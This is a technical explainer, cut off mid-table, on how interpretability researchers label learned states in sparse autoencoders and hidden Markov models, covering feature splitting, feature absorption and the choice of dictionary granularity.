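# Feature splitting, absorption and the choice of granularity when naming learned concepts

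## Unnamed learned states and how they get labels

Naming learned concepts means attaching short descriptions to the internal states of a machine-learning model. For example, a language model that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) develops internal quantities that rise on some inputs and stay at zero on others. Nobody gives these quantities a meaning during training. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained models, try to find out afterwards what each one responds to and write it down.

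A state is any learned unit that a person could name. A concept is a property of inputs that a person can state and test, such as "starts with S", and a label is a short description that links a state to a concept. States and concepts rarely match one to one. Many states may each represent part of one concept, which researchers call feature splitting. A state for a general concept may also fail to fire on some cases of that concept because a more specific state fires instead, which they call feature absorption. So whoever writes the labels also has to choose a granularity, meaning how fine or coarse the named units should be.

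An auditor may want to know whether a model represents some concept, such as that the person it is talking to is a child. She can run the model on any input and record every internal number, but the result is a table with thousands of columns that have numbers instead of names. Steven Byrnes, who lists his series on brain-like AI (2022, revised 2024) in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, expects the world model of such an AI to be a very large store of unlabelled learned variables. In one illustration he imagines ten million numbered nodes joined by a billion weighted links, where a plan is just a list of node numbers and the reader has no obvious way to tell what the plan would do.

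### Probes, and why they are not enough

If the auditor already has the concept in mind and can collect examples of it, she can skip the states and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the concept is present. She runs the model on inputs with and without the concept and records the activation vector $x$ at one layer for each input. She then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent, and tests the probe on held-out examples.

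A probe that passes this check shows little more than that the property can be read from the activations. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on a scale from its mere presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and they put a successful probe near the bottom. A claim near the top requires an intervention, which means changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. A more important limit for an audit is that probes find only what somebody thought to look for. To discover other concepts, the auditor needs an inventory of the model's own states.

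A network's neurons are poor units to label because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two features share one dimension. If both features are rarely present, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear readout loses at least half the variance of each.

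### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this crowding. It rewrites the model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the encoder and the decoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

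$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f(x)$, one for each dictionary entry, or latent. The function $\sigma$ keeps these numbers from going negative and makes most of them zero. The common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Latent $i$ is active on an input when $f_i(x) > 0$. The decoder scales each active latent's direction by $f_i(x)$ and adds the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

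Suppose the model reads the token "Sunday" and three of the SAE's 16,384 latents fire, one for days of the week, one for capital letters and one for tokens that start with S. The SAE might rebuild the activation as 2.1 times the first latent's decoder direction plus 0.8 times the second's plus 0.5 times the third's. Each latent also has an encoder, which determines when it fires, and this need not match its decoder direction perfectly.

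For a ReLU SAE, training minimises the loss

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also studies the Top-K variant, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each input. Neither version contains a term for agreement with human concepts, so a latent for "starts with S" will appear only if it helps to rebuild activations with a low sparsity penalty or, in the Top-K variant, with only $k$ latents.

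Two numbers describe an SAE for most purposes. Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Both vary widely in practice. For a single layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. Each gives the auditor a different list of latents to name.

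### Hidden Markov models

Other models have discrete states from the start. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of observations as the output of a process that sits in one of a fixed number of hidden states, emits an observation, and then moves to its next state at random. Take a toy model that reads English as a string of vowels, consonants and spaces, and that has three hidden states:

| Current state | Moves to 1 | Moves to 2 | Moves to 3 | Emits vowel | Emits consonant | Emits space |
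|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three "moves to" columns form the transition matrix, and the last three columns hold the emission probabilities. Training adjusts both to make the text as probable as possible under the model. The states are numbered arbitrarily.

An observer sees the symbols and has to infer the states. The posterior probability of a state is its probability given the observations. Suppose the observer has just seen a space, which only state 3 can emit, and the next symbol is a vowel. State 1 gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, state 2 gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and state 3 is ruled out. Dividing the weights by their total, 0.42, gives posteriors of 0.86 and 0.14. If a consonant comes next, the posterior of state 1 at the vowel rises to 0.94, because a consonant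 is more likely to follow state 1 than state 2.

"Vowel" is a reasonable label for state 1 based on the emission columns, though state 1 emits a consonant one time in ten and state 2 emits some of the vowels. The emission columns are even less helpful for labeling states in cloned hidden Markov models, where many hidden states produce the same observation and differ only in the contexts where they occur.

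A codebook is simpler than either kind of model. It assigns each input to the nearest of a fixed list of prototypes, and each resulting cluster is a state.

### How a state gets its label

Researchers usually label all of these in much the same way. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text and records how strongly each state responds at each position (for a hidden Markov model, the posterior can serve as the strength). For each state, she takes the twenty or so positions with the strongest responses, along with some surrounding text, and looks for what they have in common. If the words at those positions are "Sunday", "seven", "still" and "Susan", she labels the state "starts with S".

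Leask and colleagues note that researchers often write these descriptions by hand, using dashboards that display the examples for each latent. But at one minute per latent, describing the largest of their GPT-2 dictionaries would take over 1,600 hours. The alternative is to have a language model write the descriptions from the examples.

Descriptions also need testing, commonly by giving a person or language model the description and some fresh inputs, without the activations, and measuring how well they predict where the state fires. This is a sensible check on the wording, but Shi and colleagues point out that the network may not use a feature even if its description is good. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A high score is therefore weak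 evidence that the dictionary has captured how the model works. The procedure also starts from the strongest firings, so it doesn't examine typical ones.

### Concepts and states as sets

A label is based on examples, so it describes a set of inputs. Zhang and colleagues build their account on this observation. They contrast a Platonic view, in which a concept exists independently of its instances, with a class-nominalist view, which identifies the concept with the set of things it applies to. In practice, interpretability researchers use the second view. A concept C is then the set of inputs that have a given property, and a state S is the set of inputs on which the state is active. For a hidden Markov model, S can be the set of positions where that state has the highest posterior probability.

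This makes the quality of a label something to count:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap S|}{|S|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap S|}{|C|}$$

Precision is the share of the state's firings that belong to the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the state fires. Suppose a sample of 10,000 tokens has 200 that start with S, and a latent labeled "starts with S" fires on 150 tokens, of which 120 start with S. Its precision is 120/150 = 0.8 and its recall is 120/200 = 0.6. Zhang and colleagues summarize how well the label fits with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is about 0.69 here.

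Accuracy would be misleading here. The latent is wrong on only 110 of the 10,000 tokens (80 misses and 30 false positives), so it agrees with the concept 98.9% of the time, but an auditor who relied on it would miss two in every five instances of the concept. The gap between accuracy and recall is wider for rare concepts, which are often the ones auditors care about.

The drawback of the set view is that everything depends on the sample. If every word in the sample that starts with Q starts with "Qu", then "starts with Q" and "starts with Qu" are the same set, and counting examples cannot distinguish them. A state can also match a concept perfectly on the sample while its region of activation includes large areas with no data. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a match on the data from a match over the whole space, and a small error on one does not guarantee a small error on the other.

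Setting concepts against states gives three basic patterns:

| Match | Example | Precision of a single state | Recall of a single state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept, one state | A latent fires on tokens that start with S and on nothing else | High | High |
| One concept, many states | Separate latents fire on "sh", "st" and other openings | High | Low |
| One state, many concepts | A latent fires on pictures of tigers and on pictures of cars | Low for either concept | Can be high for both |

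The patterns can also occur together. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three latents all cover the pictures of tigers, and one of them also covers cars. Whether that latent counts as a mixture depends partly on vocabulary. It fires on a definite set of pictures, and it looks like a mixture because English has no word for tigers and cars together.

Clean matches are hard to get partly because of geometry. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate every case of the concept from everything else. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial two-dimensional data. For a cluster at the edge of the data, a single latent could reach an F1 of 1. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single latent in a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 9 reached only 0.405. The concept's shape doesn't fully explain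 that low score, because at the same L0 the best latent for the edge cluster reached only 0.475. A poor match may come from the concept or from the particular dictionary, and an auditor can't tell which from the score alone.

In a real language model, the one-to-one case seems to be rare, at least for spelling. Zhang and colleagues took 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 169,000 tokens sorted by first letter. For each letter in each SAE, they chose the most selective latent that still fired on 70% of the letter's tokens. The set of tokens the latent fired on came close to the letter's set in only 5% of these pairings. Most of the latents were too broad, responding roughly to "this letter near the start of the token". The latent for b, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

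## How one concept is divided among many latents

Most of the letter latents in Gemma-2-2B were too broad for their labels. Latents can also be too narrow, and this becomes more common as dictionaries grow. A small SAE might have one latent for technical prose where a larger SAE for the same model has separate latents for abstract algebra, gravitation and machine learning. The label "technical prose" then fits no single latent in the larger SAE.

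### From one base64 latent to three

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs of several sizes on a tiny one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, which together covered about the same tokens, and the SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

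Two of the three were easy to label. One fired mostly on letters inside base64 strings and the other mostly on digits. They had nearly the same effect on the model's next-token predictions, except that the digit latent made another digit much less likely. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token rarely has another digit after it.

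The third latent followed no obvious rule, but one token that triggered it strongly, "ICAgICAg", decodes to six spaces. Following this clue, Bricken and colleagues decoded the top examples for all three latents and found readable text only in those of the third. It was firing on base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII characters, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. "Base64" accurately describes each of the three latents, but an auditor who used only one of them to find base64 would miss many cases.

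The finer latents also differ in which next words they make more likely. In the 512-latent SAE, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower latent in the largest of the three dictionaries fired on "the" in machine-learning text and raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". This suggests that the larger dictionary has picked up a real distinction in how the model processes the two cases.

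Splitting also explains some odd latents in small dictionaries. Several fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. It is strange for the model to compute this at this layer, because it could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which. In larger dictionaries, the "P" latent split into many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the predictions. The original label described what these cases had in common but omitted what the model used them for.

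The splits do not always form a tree. Bricken and colleagues linked latents from dictionaries of different sizes if the cosine similarity between their activations, measured on the tokens where one of them fires, exceeded about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Some latents in the larger dictionaries had links to several latents in the smaller one, so latents had merged as well as split.

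### Testing for a split within one dictionary

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a particularly clear split in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105 had two latents that matched a probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fired on those starting with an uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this split a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to find and an auditor may want either the pair or the single concept.

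To count such cases they needed a test that works inside a single dictionary, without a smaller one to compare it with. For the letter L it goes as follows:

1. Put many tokens into prompts that ask for a token's first letter, record the model's activations at each token, and run the SAE on them. Keep a fifth of the tokens for testing.
2. Train a probe on all the latents at once, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Rank the latents by the size of their weights.
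3. Train an ordinary probe on the top latent alone and compute its F1 on the test tokens.
4. Do the same with the top two latents, then the top three, and so on up to fifteen.
5. If going from k latents to k + 1 raises F1 by more than 0.03, count the k + 1 latents as a split.

The score jumped between one latent and two for the letter L but stayed roughly flat for N, so one latent was nearly enough for N. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, those with lower L0 showed more splits per letter on this test. This would be expected if sparsity drives splitting, because a general latent that fires alongside a specific one adds to L0.

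Chanin and colleagues picked the threshold of 0.03 by looking at curves like the one for L, where splits produced jumps of 0.05 to 0.1. It is a sensible cut-off for splits into two or three large pieces, but it can miss small ones. Suppose every latent has perfect precision, so that F1 depends only on recall $r$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the first latent covers 20% of the concept's cases and a second adds another 5%, F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and the test counts a split. If the first latent covers 90% and the second adds 5%, F1 rises from 0.947 to 0.974. That gain is just under 0.03, so the test doesn't count a split, even though the second latent adds as many cases as in the first example.

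The test does worse when a concept is split into many small pieces. Suppose one latent covers 70% of the cases and ten others cover 3% each. Adding the first of the ten raises F1 by 0.02, and each later one raises it by less, so no step passes the threshold. The test detects no split, even though the ten latents together cover 30% of the cases. This matters because latents for single words, which account for much of the absorption described in the next section, are often about this small.

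The test can also indicate a split where there is none. If a second latent fires on the first latent's false positives, the probe can give it a negative weight, which raises F1. And because the test starts from a probe, it works only for concepts chosen in advance.

### Finer names and new content

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately. The eight GPT-2 Small SAEs of Leask and colleagues, which all used the same text, layer and sparsity coefficient, show the usual pattern:

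| Latents | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The extra latents might lower the error by dividing old concepts more finely or by representing things that the small dictionary left out. Whoever writes the labels would need to refine the old ones in the first case and add new ones in the second.

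Leask and colleagues separate the two with a method they call SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures what happens to the error. Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so they first sort the larger SAE's latents by decoder direction. If $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the larger SAE, and $v_j$ runs over all directions in the smaller one, they compute

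$$s_i = \max_j \frac{w_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

Latent $i$ is called novel if its cosine similarity to its closest match is below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent if the similarity is above 0.7.

A novel latent can be added to the smaller SAE without removing any others. When Leask and colleagues added novel latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, the additions tended to lower the error, and all of them together lowered it by almost 10%. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 3.29, against 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE also does worse on the "make sure" inputs, but the difference is about half as large (2.52 against 2.23). The same pattern holds on average over the 657 latents in the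 larger SAE that have no close match in the smaller one.

Adding a reconstruction latent usually raises the error, because the stitched SAE then adds the same component twice. If an activation has a component of length 2 along some direction, and an old latent and a new one each supply the full component, the reconstructed activation has a component of length 4. The squared error along that direction rises from 0 to 4.

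So reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues link a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger SAE whenever their similarity is above the threshold, then swap each connected cluster as a whole. If one old latent is linked to two new ones, the swap removes the old latent and adds the two new ones, which is feature splitting in the original sense. In other clusters, one new latent is linked to several old ones, which suggests composition, discussed in a later section.

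Swaps almost always lower L0, because the larger SAE represents the same content with fewer active latents. Their effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues write in their main account of the experiment that swaps lower the error on average, but in an appendix caption they write that swaps generally raise it. Both could be true if a minority of swaps reduce the error a lot.

They moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, through three sizes in between, by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest. They repeated the procedure on two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, where the similarity threshold was about 0.4 instead of 0.7.

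This separates new content from finer names because the smaller SAE is the baseline. An added latent can lower the error only if it supplies part of the activation that the smaller SAE failed to reconstruct. A finer version of an old latent mostly supplies what the smaller SAE already reconstructs. For the pair above, 657 of the 1,536 latents, or 43%, had no close match. Some of that could be variation between training runs, so Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a close match. Chance differences therefore account for perhaps 6% of the latents, and most of the 43% comes from the difference in size.

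The sorting is rougher for individual latents, since the threshold is a rule of thumb chosen by inspecting the data. For example, a latent for Labradors might have a decoder direction equal to the old "dog" direction plus an equally long new direction perpendicular to it. Its cosine similarity with "dog" would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, so it would count as a reconstruction latent even though half of its squared length comes from the new direction. An auditor who gave new labels only to the novel latents would miss the Labrador part.

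### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some splitting happens because a single direction can't represent the concept. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week roughly in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Describing a position on a circle takes two numbers, but a single latent can only add more or less of one fixed direction.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, a simple example of a feature manifold (a feature whose values form a curve or surface). The latents spread out around the circle, each firing on its own arc, and adding latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens.

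More latents reduce the reconstruction error. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the latents' directions are evenly spaced around it, and only one latent may fire at a time. A point halfway between two neighboring directions is the hardest to reconstruct, with a squared error of 0.5 with four latents, 0.15 with eight and 0.02 with twenty-four. Each latent has a narrow label such as "this stretch of the circle", and none represents the whole circle.

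Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a general lower bound on how many directions this takes. Let a feature have $d$ dimensions and length $t$, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error allowed, and let at most $k$ directions be active for it on any one input. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, the number of directions $N$ has to satisfy

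$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the error. With one active direction and an error of a tenth of the feature's length, the bound is $10\,C$ for two dimensions, $100\,C$ for three and $10{,}000\,C$ for five (with a different $C$ for each dimension). But if $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction. Two latents at right angles, plus two more for the negative values, could represent the whole circle if two of them fired at a time.

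According to Dalili and Mahdavi, a trained SAE doesn't settle on that compact solution because the sparsity penalty makes it unstable. Two perpendicular latents need a total activation of about $1.41\,t$ to rebuild a point halfway between them, while a single latent that points straight at it needs only $t$. The penalty also shrinks every active latent, in their version of the loss by the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. As a result, $d$ perpendicular latents leave an error of length $\lambda\sqrt{d}$, while one well-aligned latent would leave $\lambda$. Adding an in-between latent therefore lowers the loss. The same argument applies to the remaining gaps until every point has a latent close to it. By then the number of latents has grown in proportion to $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$.

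They formally prove only that the compact solution is not a minimum of the loss. The final count comes from repeating the argument, and it assumes that the feature always has the same length and takes every direction in its subspace equally often. Results from Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first assumption matters. When they let the points vary in length between 0.5 and 2, as well as in direction, their SAEs did not tile the shape and the loss levelled off early. If features in real models also vary in strength, splitting from this cause could be much milder than the bound suggests.

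The remedy that Dalili and Mahdavi propose is to make a whole subspace the unit that switches on and off. Their Subspace-Aware SAE, or SASA, has groups of latents instead of single ones. Group $k$ has an encoder matrix $E_k$ and a decoder matrix $D_k$ with several directions each. For an activation $h$, the SAE keeps the set $T$ of groups with the strongest response $\lVert E_k h \rVert$ and rebuilds the activation as

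$$\hat{h} = \sum_{k \in T} D_k E_k h$$

A group can use several directions without penalty, so it can represent a circle without tiling it. A separate penalty on the sum of the singular values of $D_k E_k$ shrinks the dimensions that a group doesn't need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a single feature, with one group active at a time and enough directions per group, the best solution puts the entire feature in one group.

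Their main example from a real model is time words in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues had found 35 latents for these words in a standard SAE (9 for days, 16 for months and 10 for years). In the SASA, one group of six vectors fires on days, months, years and seasons, and within the group the seasons appear in their cyclic order. The SASA explained 98.8% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, against 99.1% for a standard SAE trained on twice as much data. In a separate comparison with equal data, automatic descriptions of the SASA's groups scored about as well as descriptions of a Top-K SAE's latents (0.833 against 0.831).

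The 35 labels become one, but it isn't obvious that this is the right label. The standard SAE kept days, months and years in separate clusters, and an auditor who cares about dates of birth may want that separation. The distinctions still exist as positions within the group, but Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide interpretable coordinates inside it, and they often had to inspect the groups by hand. SASA therefore leaves fewer units to label, but some of the labelling has to be done within each unit.

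Tiling could also keep rare concepts out of the dictionary entirely. Michaud and colleagues model SAE training as assigning each additional latent to wherever it lowers the average loss most. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens can lower the average loss per token by at most about one millionth of a unit. Another latent for a concept that occurs once in a hundred tokens lowers it by the same amount if it improves that concept's reconstruction by just one part in ten thousand. If more latents keep producing such small improvements on common manifolds, training can keep assigning latents to them for a long time.

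Their model makes this precise with two exponents. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

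For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times larger covers only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents covered 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues say they don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime, because nobody has measured either exponent for the features of a real network. Heavy tiling of a low-dimensional feature should be detectable, since neighbouring latents on the same manifold would have decoder directions with cosine similarities close to 1. An auditor can check for this before assuming that each latent in a large dictionary represents a different concept.

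### The limit of a very wide dictionary

Splitting can continue even when every concept has a single direction. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under a sparsity penalty like the one for ReLU SAEs. These conditions imply that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when a particular other latent is also active. A "Labrador" latent and a "dog" latent would break this rule, because every Labrador is a dog. An optimal dictionary can avoid this by replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed, which is splitting, or by keeping a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on Labradors, which is absorption.

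Real SAEs seem to follow the rule closely. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. There were violations on French, German and computer code, so the check can fail. If SAEs follow the rule, the lack of a general latent is weaker evidence that the network lacks the general concept. A wide SAE may have latents for dog breeds and none for dogs in general even though the network represents dogs in general, because the training objective would have removed the general latent anyway.

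As the dictionary gets wider, the same pressure applies to any two latents that fire together. Suppose an input activates "dog" and "start of sentence" with strength 1 each, and the two latents' directions are at right angles. The penalty counts 2 units of activation. A new latent pointing in the input's exact direction could rebuild it equally well with $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, units. If there are enough latents, the loss keeps falling as specialised latents each replace two general ones, until every input activates at most one latent.

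Splitting ends when each ray of data has its own latent. A ray is a half-line that starts at the decoder's offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. Inputs on the same ray differ only in how far along it they are, so they can share a latent. Dorrell illustrates this with two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, where a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. Extra width alone doesn't cause splitting if the data lie on a few rays. In a language model's activations, the surrounding text shifts each token's vector a little, so there could be nearly as many rays as tokens.

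The result describes an idealised dictionary. It assumes that each input gets the best possible set of activations, but the flat boundaries of a standard SAE's encoder can't always separate one ray from its neighbours. The limit also needs an enormous dictionary. Dorrell's guarantee that training cannot get stuck in a worse solution requires at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ data points, which he calls unrealistic. For the 300 million tokens behind each of the GPT-2 dictionaries above, that would be about $4.5 \times 10^{16}$ latents. Even one latent per token would require a dictionary some 3,000 times larger than the largest of the eight.

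The sparsity coefficient can also stop splitting earlier. In Dorrell's analysis, a new latent can lower the loss only if some input still has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda$, and inputs within $\lambda$ of the offset need no latent. With a larger $\lambda$, latents can therefore stay coarser, however wide the dictionary is.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries only approximate. In Dorrell's limit, such a dictionary returns rays. The idealised features and the rays are the same if every input contains just one feature, as with the arms of the cross. But if "dog" can occur at the start or in the middle of a sentence, each combination of word and position gets its own latent, and the dictionary doesn't contain the idealised "dog" feature.

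## How a general latent loses cases to specific ones

A latent can appear to represent "starts with S" and still miss some words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S and classifies them with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". The model can spell the word, and a probe trained on the same layer's activations classifies it correctly, so those activations do contain information about its first letter.

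A different latent, number 1085, fires on variants of a single word, such as "short" and "SHORT". A researcher who looked at its top examples would label it "short", while the top examples for latent 6510 would lead to the label "starts with S". Both labels fit their examples, but an auditor couldn't tell from them that a search for S words with latent 6510 will miss "short".

### What carries the first letter of "short"

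This is a case of feature absorption, since the latent for "short" now includes the "starts with S" direction. To show this, Chanin and colleagues first compared decoder directions with the probe's direction. Latent 1085, the one for "short", has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words. A latent's contribution along a direction is its activation times its component in that direction, so the two latents add similar amounts of "starts with S".

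They then tested whether the model uses this contribution. Their prompts give the first letters of two words, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", and ask for the first letter of a third. At the position of the third word, they set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g[l]$ is the model's raw output score for the letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so that inserting the SAE would not change the model's behaviour by itself. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5.

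Removing latent 1085 could also ruin the spelling because the latent encodes which word is being read, even if it has no separate component for the letter. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent that lies along the probe's direction and ablated what was left. The large effect disappeared, so the spelling depends almost entirely on the component that "short" shares with other S words. This is good evidence, though Shi and colleagues point out that it covers one latent in one dictionary.

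### Why silence lowers the loss

The same thing happens in a toy model where the true features are known. Chanin and colleagues generated inputs from four features whose directions were at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly.

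They then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one, so that it occurred only when its parent was also present. The child still appeared on 5% of inputs. After training, the parent latent fired only when the parent was present without the child, and the child latent's decoder direction had become the sum of both features. The latents for the two independent features did not change.

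The sparsity penalty explains the result, and the arithmetic is the same as for "dog" and "start of sentence" in the previous section. If every decoder direction has length 1, one latent pointing in the combined direction reconstructs an input with both features at a penalty of 1.414, instead of 2 with a separate latent for each.

| Input | Share of inputs | Cost with separate latents | Cost with absorption |
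|---|---|---|---|
| Parent without child | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1.414 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.271 |

Absorption cuts the average loss by about a tenth and reduces the number of active latents on a child input from two to one. Both solutions rebuild every input perfectly, so the reconstruction term does not favor separate latents.

Chanin and colleagues also give a more general argument, in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's, perpendicular and of length 1. The two latents have encoder directions $e_1, e_2$ and decoder directions $d_1, d_2$:

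$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2$$

$$d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

If only the parent is present, the parent latent has activation 1 and the child latent 0, which rebuilds $f_1$. If both are present, the activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of inputs with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with only the parent. The average sparsity cost is

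$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the parent latent does not fire on any child input. The slope is $-p_{11}$, so the reduction is larger when the child is more common. If this carries over to real SAEs, a general latent is most likely to miss the specific cases that are common enough to matter for the loss.

With the toy model's numbers, the formula gives a drop from 0.30 to 0.25, which is larger than the drop in the table because $d_2$ grows to a length of $\sqrt{2}$ and the formula has no penalty for that length. If decoder directions must keep length 1, the penalty for a child input becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This still falls as $\delta$ increases, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.414 at $\delta = 1$, so the argument also works for SAEs with normalised decoders.

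Shi and colleagues object that the proof covers only one family of solutions, so it doesn't establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. They are right, but the proof does show that a pair of latents with no absorption isn't a minimum of the loss in this setting, because a little absorption always lowers the loss.

Removing the sparsity penalty doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed average number of active latents per input, on a toy model with twelve features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15%. Inputs therefore averaged 2.14 features, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents. Full absorption frees one latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child, which lowers the average number needed to 1.90, below the limit. The trained SAE showed a clear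 absorption pattern.

### Partial absorption

In the toy models so far, every feature had the same strength whenever it was present. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent no longer switched off completely:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
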